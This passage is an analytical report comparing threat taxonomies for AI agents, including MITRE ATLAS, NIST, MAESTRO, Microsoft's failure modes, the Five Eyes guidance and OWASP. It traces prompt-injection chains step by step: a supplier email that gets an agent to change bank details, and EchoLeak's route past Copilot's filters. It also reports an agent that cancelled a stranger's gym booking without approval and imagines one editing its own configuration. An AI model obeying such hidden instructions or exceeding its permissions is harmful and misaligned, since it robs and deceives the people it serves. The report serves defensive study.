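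The reasoning about chokepoints is sound, but four cases are too few to establish which steps are most likely. Researchers choose what to demonstrate partly for its novelty, so their choices may differ from an attacker's. MITRE also uses maturity to estimate real-world likelihood, although the maturity grades record only whether someone has used a technique. The report describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw" but finds that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. These claims are consistent only if "new" means new to the catalogue.

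The weaknesses in the table are more useful than the ranking because most of them come from one design choice. OpenClaw let a single agent read material from strangers, remember it and act on it with wide permissions. A picture desk using any other product makes the same choice if its agent opens unknown websites and writes to the newsroom's main archive. OpenClaw's developers have since organised their draft threat model around ATLAS, which suggests that the catalogue works as a design checklist as well as a record of attacks.

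### How ATLAS relates to ATT&CK

ATLAS borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's much larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers ways of reaching a model, from sending it questions to learning its internal workings, and "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. Some techniques also link to ATT&CK counterparts, so a team that already sorts its alerts by ATT&CK can add ATLAS without starting again.

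Investigators need both catalogues to describe many attacks on agents. In the first OpenClaw case, leaving a control panel open to the internet was an ordinary security mistake, while gaining control through the chat depended on the agent. An investigator who used only ATLAS might give the open panel too little attention.

ATT&CK and ATLAS no longer match exactly. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its "defense evasion" tactic in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), but ATLAS 2026.07 still has a single tactic of that name. Comparisons of totals across the two catalogues need to account for this difference.

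ATLAS deals with attacks on AI systems, whereas ATT&CK has begun to cover attackers who use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, tests how well ATT&CK describes such attackers. It matches the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to ATT&CK techniques. It then gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage.

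All 13,873 recorded actions fitted an existing category, but the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The highest-scoring attacker, which ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used 30 techniques. The median was 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. This attacker stood out because its software let the model choose and carry out one step after another with little human help, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. Anthropic devised the score itself, so the exact correlation deserves little weight, but the spying campaign illustrates how a list of steps leaves out how quickly they follow one another and who, or what, decides on the next one. MITRE added techniques involving AI in October 2026, so the gap in ATT&CK may since have narrowed.

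### NIST's taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the attacker's position instead of by steps. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues first separate predictive from generative AI, then sort attacks by when they happen, for example during training or after release, and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

The goal is the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on availability stops a system from working properly, an attack on integrity makes it produce wrong results, and an attack on privacy extracts information. Generative AI adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system may be used. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which fits awkwardly with the others because the supply chain is a route into the system rather than a goal.

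Attackers differ in their access to the system. One may be able to change the training data, another only to send questions, and a third only to put text on a web page that the system might read. They also differ in knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know the model's inner workings, to "black-box" attackers, who see only its answers. NIST's examples include people whose glasses caused recognition systems in high-security settings to misidentify them. A white-box attacker can calculate which pattern will fool such a system, while a black-box attacker has to experiment, or develop the pattern on another model and hope that it transfers. Keeping a model secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

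Sorting by the attacker's goal separates attacks that start the same way. A hidden line on a web page could make the picture desk's agent stall, report that no earlier copy of a photograph exists, or send out the contents of the shared folder. All three are indirect prompt injection, which NIST lists under availability, integrity and privacy. The desk might just restart a stalled agent, but someone would need to recheck the photograph after a false report, and after a leak the desk may have to tell the people affected.

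NIST numbers its entries so that others can refer to them, and Vassilev expects the index to help companies build products that check compliance. But the numbering isn't consistent. Indirect prompt injection has the same number under all three goals, while model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has a different number under each of its three headings. A simple count of the entries a product covers would therefore include model poisoning three times and indirect prompt injection once.

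The 2025 edition's section on agents takes up less than a page, although its longer treatment of indirect prompt injection also applies to them, and its index has an entry for "compromising connected resources". It has no category for attacks that pass from one agent to another. NIST (2026) describes the draft that followed in November 2026 as focused on attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations, with a separate index for them. Organisations can start using the draft's vocabulary, but they should wait for the final version before writing its entry numbers into contracts or software.

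### Detection, testing and harm without an attacker

A list of attacker steps is useful to people who monitor systems for attacks, because they can set alerts for particular steps, such as a change to an agent's configuration, a search for credentials, or an outgoing message soon after the agent opens an unfamiliar page. ThreatConnect's software already tags incoming reports about attackers with ATLAS techniques. ATT&CK includes 703 detection strategies for company networks. MITRE's autumn 2025 inventory of ATLAS included mitigations but no detection strategies, so teams using it had to work out more of the alerts themselves.

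Testers can use the same list to plan mock attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and code for this, which MITRE planned to connect to Caldera, its software for simulating attackers. The first scenarios involved prompt injection against company chatbots. They are a reasonable beginning, but even if a chatbot resists injection, the shop would still know little about what would happen to an agent that can issue refunds.

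Sundar's research centre at MITRE examined 144 detection rules for Windows and found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't by itself show how deep or good the detection is. The same caution applies to ticking off techniques in ATLAS. If an agent leaks data through a calendar invitation, an alert for data theft by email may miss it.

A more basic limit of both catalogues is that they assume an attacker. In ATLAS, the descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with what "the adversary" is doing. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explicitly leave out design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. Suppose the picture desk's agent lacks permission to save its note and edits its own configuration to get the job done. The log would show the same change as in an attack. An analyst working from ATLAS would label it "modify agent configuration" and look for the injected text or stolen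 password that led to it, but neither would exist.

This is closer to what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, for which their guidance recommends monitoring, shutdown and stronger containment before the agent resumes work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 workshop, also considers harm from malfunction and unintended actions, and NIST plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST's attack taxonomy, however, does not cover agents that go wrong without an attacker.

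Alerts remain useful in these cases if they respond to the agent's actions. An alert that fires whenever an agent changes its own permissions will catch both the picture desk's overeager agent and a hijacked one. A filter for hostile instructions will miss the overeager agent and detect the hijacking only some of the time.

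## Classification by system layer and by kind of failure

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is the Cloud Security Alliance's threat-modelling method, used to identify what could go wrong in each part of an agent system. Huang (2025) introduced it in February 2025, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, because he found that older methods missed much of what is new about agents. STRIDE, for example, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It covers tampering with an agent's data, but Huang argues that it doesn't deal with poisoned training data or with agents that affect one another. He finds similar gaps in PASTA, a seven-stage method that runs from an organisation's objectives to the impact of possible attacks.

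### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Huang divides an agent system into seven layers and lists 50 threats across them. The table gives a selection.

| Layer | What it contains | Some of the threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model | Inputs crafted to fool the model, hidden triggers, theft of the model, poisoned training data |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the software that searches them | Stolen or altered data, hostile content in the material the agent retrieves |
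| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits developers use to build the agent | Hostile code in a library, badly checked input, agents that get around the framework's controls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agent | Tampered software packages, hijacked computing power, movement from one compromised machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alerts | Rigged tests, falsified logs, private data leaking through logs |
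| 6. Security and compliance | Protective measures across all the other layers | Poisoned, hijacked or biased AI security agents |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications, marketplaces and other agents | Impersonation, tool misuse, goal manipulation, fake reviews, repudiation |

Huang assumes at layer 6 that companies also use AI agents as security tools, and all seven threats he lists there concern such agents. The list is therefore of little use to a company with ordinary security software. Layer 7 has 13 threats, the most of any layer. They include tool misuse and goal manipulation, although the weakness behind either may lie in how a developer connected the tools at layer 3.

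Denial of service appears at four layers, which supports OWASP's complaint that MAESTRO covers many threats that aren't specific to agents. Prompt injection isn't on any of the seven lists. Huang mentions it only later, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of input. An analyst who used only the lists could miss prompt injection, even though it is the most important attack on an agent that reads untrusted text.

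Huang puts threats that cross layers in a separate category and names five kinds: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage and "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to others. In his example, an attacker breaks into the container where an agent runs (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The model (layer 1) then learns from that data at its next update.

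The method has six steps. Analysts divide the system into layers, go through each layer's threats, look for threats that cross layers, rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan countermeasures, and put them in place and keep monitoring. The third step is the least developed, since Huang tells analysts to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect others but gives no procedure for it.

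### Following a poisoned email through the layers

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to read emails from suppliers and update its supplier database. The language model is layer 1. Layer 2 holds the database and the agent's notes on each supplier. Layer 3 is the software that passes each email to the model and carries out the model's tool requests. The agent runs on a cloud server (layer 4), which sends its logs to a monitoring system (layer 5). Layer 6 contains the rules on who may change which record. Layer 7 includes the suppliers, the purchasing staff and the payment system that reads the database.

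An attacker sends an email that looks like a routine late-delivery notice. It contains hidden instructions for AI systems to replace the supplier's bank account number and to record that the supplier has confirmed all future changes by phone.

1. The email comes in from layer 7, through a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone.
2. The layer 3 software adds the whole email to the model's input, including the hidden text.
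3. The model (layer 1) takes the hidden text for an instruction. It requests a new delivery date, a new account number and a new note.
4. The layer 3 software checks whether the agent may write to the database. It may, so the software carries out all three requests.
5. The database and the notes (layer 2) now contain false information.
6. The log (layer 5) shows a routine update by an authorised agent, and no alert goes off.
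7. The payment system (layer 7) pays the supplier's next invoice to the attacker. When another change of account arrives a month later, the agent finds its own note and sees no reason for doubt.

Layer 4 is not involved here, though it would be if the agent could also run commands on its server. At layer 6, a rule that the agent may never change bank details would prevent the theft, but the false note would stay in the agent's memory and could mislead it about something else, so the company would have to deal with the note as well. It would also have to involve whoever runs the payment system, who may not think of that system as part of an AI agent.

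This sequence comes from following the email, and Huang's lists of threats would not have produced it. A community playbook for MAESTRO partly addresses this gap. Its ten phases include mapping the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, then mapping how valuable data moves, before identifying threats.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a similar chain in software. They built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans an agent's source code for threats, and tested it on a typical agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found nine threats among 24 assets and 169 data flows. It traced a user's message through the model and the software that chooses tools to the tools themselves, and found no check on the way. Because the agent stored its conversations,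 one successful injection could affect later conversations. Four of the findings were gaps that a security team might put off fixing, but together they meant that nothing checked the input between the user and the database.

Huang devised the method, so this demonstration is not independent. Leath and Huang also report that every agent with tools has critical findings. If so, a company can't use those findings to decide which agent to fix first. TITO mainly covers layers 1 to 3, because those are visible in code. It would probably miss the flaw in the manufacturer's payment system, which accepts whatever account number it finds. Leath and Huang also place tools at layer 4, which in Huang's original scheme contains servers and cloud services, so two analysts could easily assign the same tool to different layers.

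### A list or a method

OWASP's worry that methods such as MAESTRO put newcomers off is reasonable. Users of the playbook have to supply an inventory of components, a description of the data flows, the applicable regulations and the organisation's appetite for risk before they can identify any threats. The playbook also offers a 30-minute version. The playbook's numbering can also confuse beginners, because it assigns T16 to T47 to its own threats, while OWASP now uses T16 and T17 for protocol abuse and supply chain compromise.

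Leath and Huang answer that a list of isolated findings cannot show how small gaps combine into a complete attack. The supplier email example supports this. Someone working from a list might record goal manipulation, tool misuse and memory poisoning as three separate items and decide that the company can accept each one.

Organisations can use MAESTRO and OWASP's threat list together. MAESTRO's *Overview* in the playbook describes the method as a complement to the list, and OWASP used MAESTRO in an April 2025 guide to systems with several agents. A small team can start with the list, pick the most plausible hostile input and trace it all the way through the system. Most of the benefit comes from the tracing, which doesn't require a seven-layer diagram.

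### MAESTRO version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June 2026, expands the method from seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The domains follow a reference architecture, a general plan of an agent system's parts, that the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) presented on the same day:

- Layers 1 to 3: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
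- Layers 4 to 7: agency, environment and execution.
- Layers 8 to 10: governance and accountability.

Version 2 also has layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that apply across the other layers. Together they form a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls over what agents may do. Under this design, the manufacturer would run the rule on bank details and the log of changes as services shared by all its agents, which is sensible if it has more than one.

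The new version is a draft that the Alliance released for open peer review. In September 2026 the paper's page still carried that label, and no final text had been announced. The Alliance may have stopped accepting comments by then, since a companion paper on definitions, the Alliance's other *AI Agents* (2026), kept the same label after its review closed on 10 July. In late November the Alliance's website listed the architecture paper as unavailable.

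Anyone who needs a stable reference should therefore use the 2025 version for now and refer to layers by name rather than number. Infrastructure is layer 4 in that version but falls somewhere in layers 1 to 3 of the new architecture, so "layer 4" without a name in an older threat model could soon mislead readers.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

Classifying a failure by system layer shows where it occurred. Microsoft's AI Red Team instead sorts failures by the kind of harm they cause and by whether they first arose with agents. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first version of this taxonomy on 24 April 2025.

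A security failure costs the system its confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure harms users or society, for example when an agent gives one group of people worse service than another. A "novel" failure occurs only with agents, such as a fault in the messages between them. An "existing" failure also occurs in other AI systems but becomes likelier or more damaging with agents. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, place 27 failure modes in the resulting four groups:

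| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Compromise, injection or impersonation of an agent; manipulation of an agent's flow; poisoning when someone provisions an agent; jailbreaks involving several agents | Intra-agent responsible AI issues; harms of allocation among several users; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation that endangers users |
| Existing | Indirect prompt injection; poisoning or theft of memory; poisoning of a chosen knowledge base; incorrect permissions; excessive agency; weak isolation; exhausted resources; compromised or malicious functions; ways round human approval; lost records of where data came from | Hallucinations; misread instructions; amplified bias; impersonation of a user; one-sided emotional attachment to an agent; too little transparency and accountability; information too unclear for users to give meaningful consent |

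The safety column includes harm that needs no attacker, which MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy leave out. One example is organisational knowledge loss. If the manufacturer's buyers stop dealing with suppliers themselves, there may be nobody left who would find a supplier's sudden change of bank odd. The line between the columns is unclear in places. For example, impersonating an agent counts as a security failure, but impersonating a user counts as a safety failure.

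The existing group includes indirect prompt injection, which Bryan and colleagues consider potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. It also includes memory poisoning and incorrect permissions, so someone who read only the novel failures would miss every main step of the attack on the manufacturer. The whitepaper's own case study is an attack of this type, in which commands inside a harmless-looking email corrupt an email assistant's memory so that the attacker can later extract data.

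Bryan and colleagues list the effects of failures separately, which avoids some of the overlap in OWASP's lists. They distinguish agent misalignment, in which the agent pursues a purpose its user or creator didn't want, from agent action abuse, in which it keeps its original purpose but also carries out the attacker's. The manufacturer's agent is an example of action abuse because it updates the delivery date correctly while also changing the bank account. A purchasing clerk who checked only whether the agent had done its job would miss the changed account.

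The team compiled the taxonomy by cataloguing failures from its own attacks on Microsoft's agents, having research, security and product groups across the company vet the results, and interviewing outside developers of agents. It also reviewed code and published research. Because the team also considered systems that nobody had built yet, an entry in the 2025 version does not prove that the failure had ever happened. The team left out weaknesses that agents inherit from their models, unless being part of an agent adds something to them.

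### What a year of testing added

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0 on 4 June 2026, after 12 months of test attacks on agents in use. It adds seven failure modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, prompt template or tool description from a third party contains instructions in ordinary language that change what the agent does. A scan for malicious code may find nothing, because there is no such code.
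- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent that coordinates the work believes it.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent, for example in text too small for people to read.
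- Session context contamination: material planted early in a long session biases later steps, although no single step sets off a safeguard.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols themselves, for example with a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules that decide when it must ask a person.

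All seven additions involve or help an attacker, so they extend the security side of the taxonomy and leave the safety side unchanged. Microsoft added them partly because the technology spread so quickly. It counts 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 for software related to MCP, and a security audit of OpenClaw shortly after its launch found 512. Microsoft also saw agents that operate a screen move from research into everyday products, and the taxonomy's first version had no dedicated entry for them.

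The additions are better supported by evidence than many of the original entries. Many of the testers' most damaging attacks depended on system details, which they had often obtained just by asking the agent. That supports MITRE's decision to treat discovery as a separate step. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way into the system, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, which took only one successful injection. The failure they exploited most consistently was a bypass of human approval.

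Microsoft describes these frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts in its announcement. Testers also keep trying until something works, so their results are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than of how often real attacks occur.

### The five risk categories of the Five Eyes guidance

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes cyber agencies addresses organisations that are deciding how to adopt agents. Its five categories are broader than Microsoft's failure modes:

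- Privilege risks come from agents with too much access, and from stolen or faked identities.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices when someone sets the system up. One is to check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so that it can keep acting on an approval that is no longer valid.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly or harmfully, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
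- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One error can spread through the whole system, and an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action or who should answer for it. Agents may hand tasks to further agents out of the operator's sight, and even identical prompts can lead to different actions.

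To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs security updates on a company's devices and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of network traffic.

This case seems misclassified as mainly a behaviour risk, since the agent did exactly what the insider asked. The company had given the agent permission to delete logs and let it use that permission for someone who lacked it. That makes the agent a confused deputy and the case a privilege risk. It is also an accountability risk, because the deletion destroys evidence. Other subjects also fall into more than one category. Third-party components appear under both design and structure. Hallucinations count as a structural risk when they spread between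 components and as an accountability risk when a model answers beyond its knowledge.

The Five Eyes categories are too loose for counting incidents, but they work well as a meeting agenda, particularly because accountability is a separate category, unlike in OWASP's Top 10. Using them, the manufacturer would ask whether its agent needs to change bank details at all, whether anyone has reviewed the agent's permissions since it was installed, and what the agent does with instructions inside an email. It would also ask which other systems rely on the database, and whether anyone could tell from the log that a stranger's email had caused the change.

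## How far the taxonomies agree and what evidence they rest on

Classifying the same event under each framework is the easiest way to see how they differ, and two well-documented events are useful for this. In EchoLeak, researchers acting as attackers found a way to make Microsoft's Copilot disclose a company's internal data. In Australia in August 2026, a man's own agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, although nobody had attacked the agent.

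### EchoLeak

Researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past one protection after another:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts would catch a blunt command to ignore all previous instructions, but it lets this email through.
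2. The employee later asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive details it has found into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removes ordinary links but misses those whose address appears separately at the end of the text.
4. The address is that of an image, so the chat window tries to load it immediately, without a click.
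5. The browser's rules block images from unknown sites, but they allow a Microsoft Teams preview service that will fetch any address it receives. That service delivers the data to the attacker.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing unusual beyond a broken image. The attack needed the image because Copilot could not send emails by itself. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, the assistant sends the data out in a reply.

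Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists its severity score as 9.3 (critical) and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

### The Australian booking agent

A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE had investigated in February, to book gym classes for him. Minutes later, the agent reported that it could book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym was supposed to allow (Schneier, *AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent could book months ahead.

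Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had removed the first customer on the list while testing what it could do. It had found that the booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

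### The two incidents in five frameworks

In the table, "published" means that the framework's publisher made the classification. "Judgement" means that the placement is based on the framework's definitions, and the publisher might disagree with it.

| Framework | EchoLeak | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Published: goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Judgement: rogue agents (ASI10), possibly tool misuse (ASI02) |
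| OWASP's 17 threats | Judgement: goal manipulation (T6), tool misuse (T2) | Judgement: misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Judgement: indirect prompt injection (execution), then collection and exfiltration | Judgement: no suitable category, because every tactic assumes an adversary |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Judgement: data leakage across layers, from the sender (7) through the retrieved email (2) and the agent's software (3) to the model (1) and back out | Judgement: no exact match; tool misuse (layer 7) is the nearest |
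| Microsoft's failure modes | Judgement: indirect prompt injection, with agent action abuse as the effect | Judgement: misread instructions or excessive agency, with agent misalignment as the effect |
| Five Eyes guidance | Judgement: behaviour risk (malicious exploitation) | Published: behaviour risk (goal misalignment and unintended behaviour) |

The frameworks agree fairly well on EchoLeak. All of them cover attacks in which an outsider's text changes what an agent does, but they use different names for it. Microsoft alone uses three: "cross prompt injection attempts" for what its filter is meant to catch, "AI command injection" in its public notice of the flaw, and "indirect prompt injection" in its AI Red Team's taxonomy. Aim Security calls it "LLM scope violation". An analyst who searches old reports for only one of these terms could easily miss reports that use the others.

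Some of the terms also differ in meaning. "Injection" describes how the attacker got in, while OWASP's "goal hijack" describes what changed afterwards. "Goal hijack" fits this attack only loosely, because Copilot could still answer the employee's question. Microsoft's "action abuse" is more accurate because it describes an agent that keeps its own purpose but also carries out the attacker's. OWASP's memory label fits only if an email waiting in a mailbox counts as stored context, since the attack didn't need to plant anything in Copilot's own memory.

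The frameworks agree less about the booking agent. ATLAS has no category for it. The Five Eyes guidance puts both incidents under behaviour risks, so a manager who counted incidents by its five main categories could not tell a hijacked agent from an overeager one.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes the agent's behaviour as specification gaming, finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. This description only partly fits the removal. According to Schneier, Andrew asked whether something was possible, and removing the person at the front would have moved him from fourth place to third. The agent seems to have treated a question as permission to experiment on a live system, which is closer to Microsoft's "misread instructions". The label matters because a more carefully worded goal might prevent specification gaming, but this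 agent also needed a rule against testing on other people's bookings.

*Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the incident in a third way, saying that the AI system was "used and misused". "Misuse" usually implies that a person intended the harm, but nothing in the accounts suggests that Andrew wanted a stranger removed. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

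The five frameworks mainly help organisations protect agents that they build or run. None deals well with harm to someone like the victim here, who was a customer of a gym whose booking system had a flaw. A review of the agent's permissions might have found nothing wrong, because the excessive access came from the gym's system. The Directorate does address this in its notice on the incident, where it tells online services to expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale.

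### Three kinds of evidence

The lists rest on expert judgement, demonstrations and reported incidents in different proportions. Huang derived MAESTRO's threats mostly by reasoning about how agent systems fit together. ASD's ACSC illustrates each of its five categories with a scenario about an unnamed organisation. Microsoft's 2026 additions come from its own test attacks. MITRE's maturity grades distinguish research, demonstrations and real attacks. OWASP's agentic Top 10 relies on expert judgement, with named cases for some entries.

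EchoLeak is one of those cases, and it shows how loosely people use "real-world" in this field. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it to support the claim that early users of agents have already encountered these risks. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to extract data from a production system, but their own timeline records no exploitation outside research. Because EchoLeak involved a real product but no known victim, it would by itself justify the grade "demonstrated" on MITRE's scale, but not "realized".

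The booking incident had a real victim, but one case can't show how often agents do such things. Demonstrations tend to favour novel attacks. Expert judgement can cover threats that have not yet happened, but experts may overrate the threats most discussed in their field. It makes sense to combine these sources, as OWASP did in 2026 for its older list, which covers language-model applications.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

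OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. This list covers models used as software components, whereas the agentic Top 10 covers models that act. As before, practitioners voted on the risks. OWASP then compared the vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for the rest.

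Suppose each risk had two hypothetical scores out of 100, one from the vote and one from the incident record. With these weights, a risk with 95 in the vote and 10 in the record would get about 74 overall, while a risk with 30 in the vote and 90 in the record would get 45. The record can raise or lower a risk's overall score, but it can hardly outweigh a strong vote.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
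|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in searchable document stores) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

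The rankings by practitioner vote and by incidents differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. They ranked misinformation, defined here as wrong or unsupported output that looks credible, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Its rise from ninth to seventh is the clearest effect of the new data.

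Only some of the ranking changes came from the incidents. Excessive agency rose because both votes and incidents supported a higher rank. Unbounded consumption rose after OWASP redefined it around cost, since attackers can now trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. Improper output handling fell five places, even though its entry now covers chat windows that automatically load external images, the weakness EchoLeak used. Invicti attributes the drop to the risks above it becoming more urgent.

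OWASP kept prompt injection first despite its low count in public databases because of what it calls a defence effect. On this account, companies fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks are recorded and the count understates the danger. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because of how analysts classify cases. A single case often fits several categories. EchoLeak, for example, could count as prompt injection or as disclosure of sensitive information. If analysts tend to classify such cases by their consequences, injection will look rare regardless of how good the defences are.

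OWASP also reads the counts in opposite ways, treating few injection incidents as a sign of good defence and many misinformation incidents as a sign of neglected danger. Both readings may be right, but the data can't confirm them because vulnerability databases record flaws that someone found and reported, including flaws like EchoLeak that never hurt anyone. To test whether good defence reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare well-defended companies with poorly defended ones.

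The new method is still an improvement, because readers can now see where expert opinion and incident records disagree. In OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describes the change as testing the community's expertise against thousands of incidents. OWASP published the agentic Top 10 eight months before it first used this method, so the order of ASI01 to ASI10 can't be taken as a ranking by recorded harm.

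### What academic comparisons measured

Researchers have also tried to measure how well the frameworks cover the risks of agents. Their percentages look contradictory because they are percentages of different things.

In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 93% of the recorded events fit under the headings of OWASP's agentic Top 10. The list of risks in *SingGuard-NSFA* covered only 60% of the Top 10 and 47% of the 17 threats, but these figures measure how many of OWASP's headings also appear in another list. They may be low because that list is narrow rather than because OWASP's lists are flawed.

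The 93% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because broad headings can cover almost any event. A single heading called "agent does harm" would cover every incident without helping anyone choose a defence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* starts from possible threats instead of past events, which let it find gaps that may not yet appear in any incident record.

Reddy and Gujral worked in more detail but covered only one attack, EchoLeak. They divided it into six steps and matched each one to three catalogues: OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications, its 2021 list for ordinary web applications, and SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The attack matched five of the ten entries in the language-model list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. Every step also matched at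 least one NIST control. The mapping depends on the two researchers' judgement, but it shows defenders where each measure should have worked.

Their table labels excessive agency LLM08, which was correct in 2023, but OWASP has since changed what that number means. LLM08 meant weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in the 2025 edition, and it means hidden context exposure in the 2026 edition. A contract or audit that cites "LLM08" without a year could therefore refer to any of three risks. OWASP now puts its links to nine other frameworks in one appendix and states which version of each it used. Three of the nine are OWASP's own, so some of the agreement in that appendix is between OWASP projects.

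### The dispute over separate frameworks

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to secure agents within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating agent security as a separate discipline. ASD's ACSC reasons that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. They run on ordinary hardware, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same attacks as other IT systems. A company that already controls identities, monitors its systems and prepares for incidents can extend those practices to agents. A separate programme would risk applying different rules to an agent and to the database it reads.

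By contrast, Huang designed the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO to fill gaps in older methods, and OWASP wrote separate lists for agents. TechRepublic goes further and describes each of the ten agentic risks as a fundamentally different threat model from those of traditional software. That is an exaggeration for supply chain compromise and excessive access, but it is easier to defend for prompt injection, where the program can't reliably distinguish data from commands.

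The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Five Eyes guidance recommends the specialist lists too. It also says that rules designed for human users don't always suit agents, and that existing frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This last criticism was partly out of date when the agencies published it in May 2026. It names OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, but the agentic Top 10 had been out for five months and appears in the guidance's own reading list. MITRE had also been adding techniques for agents to ATLAS since the previous autumn.

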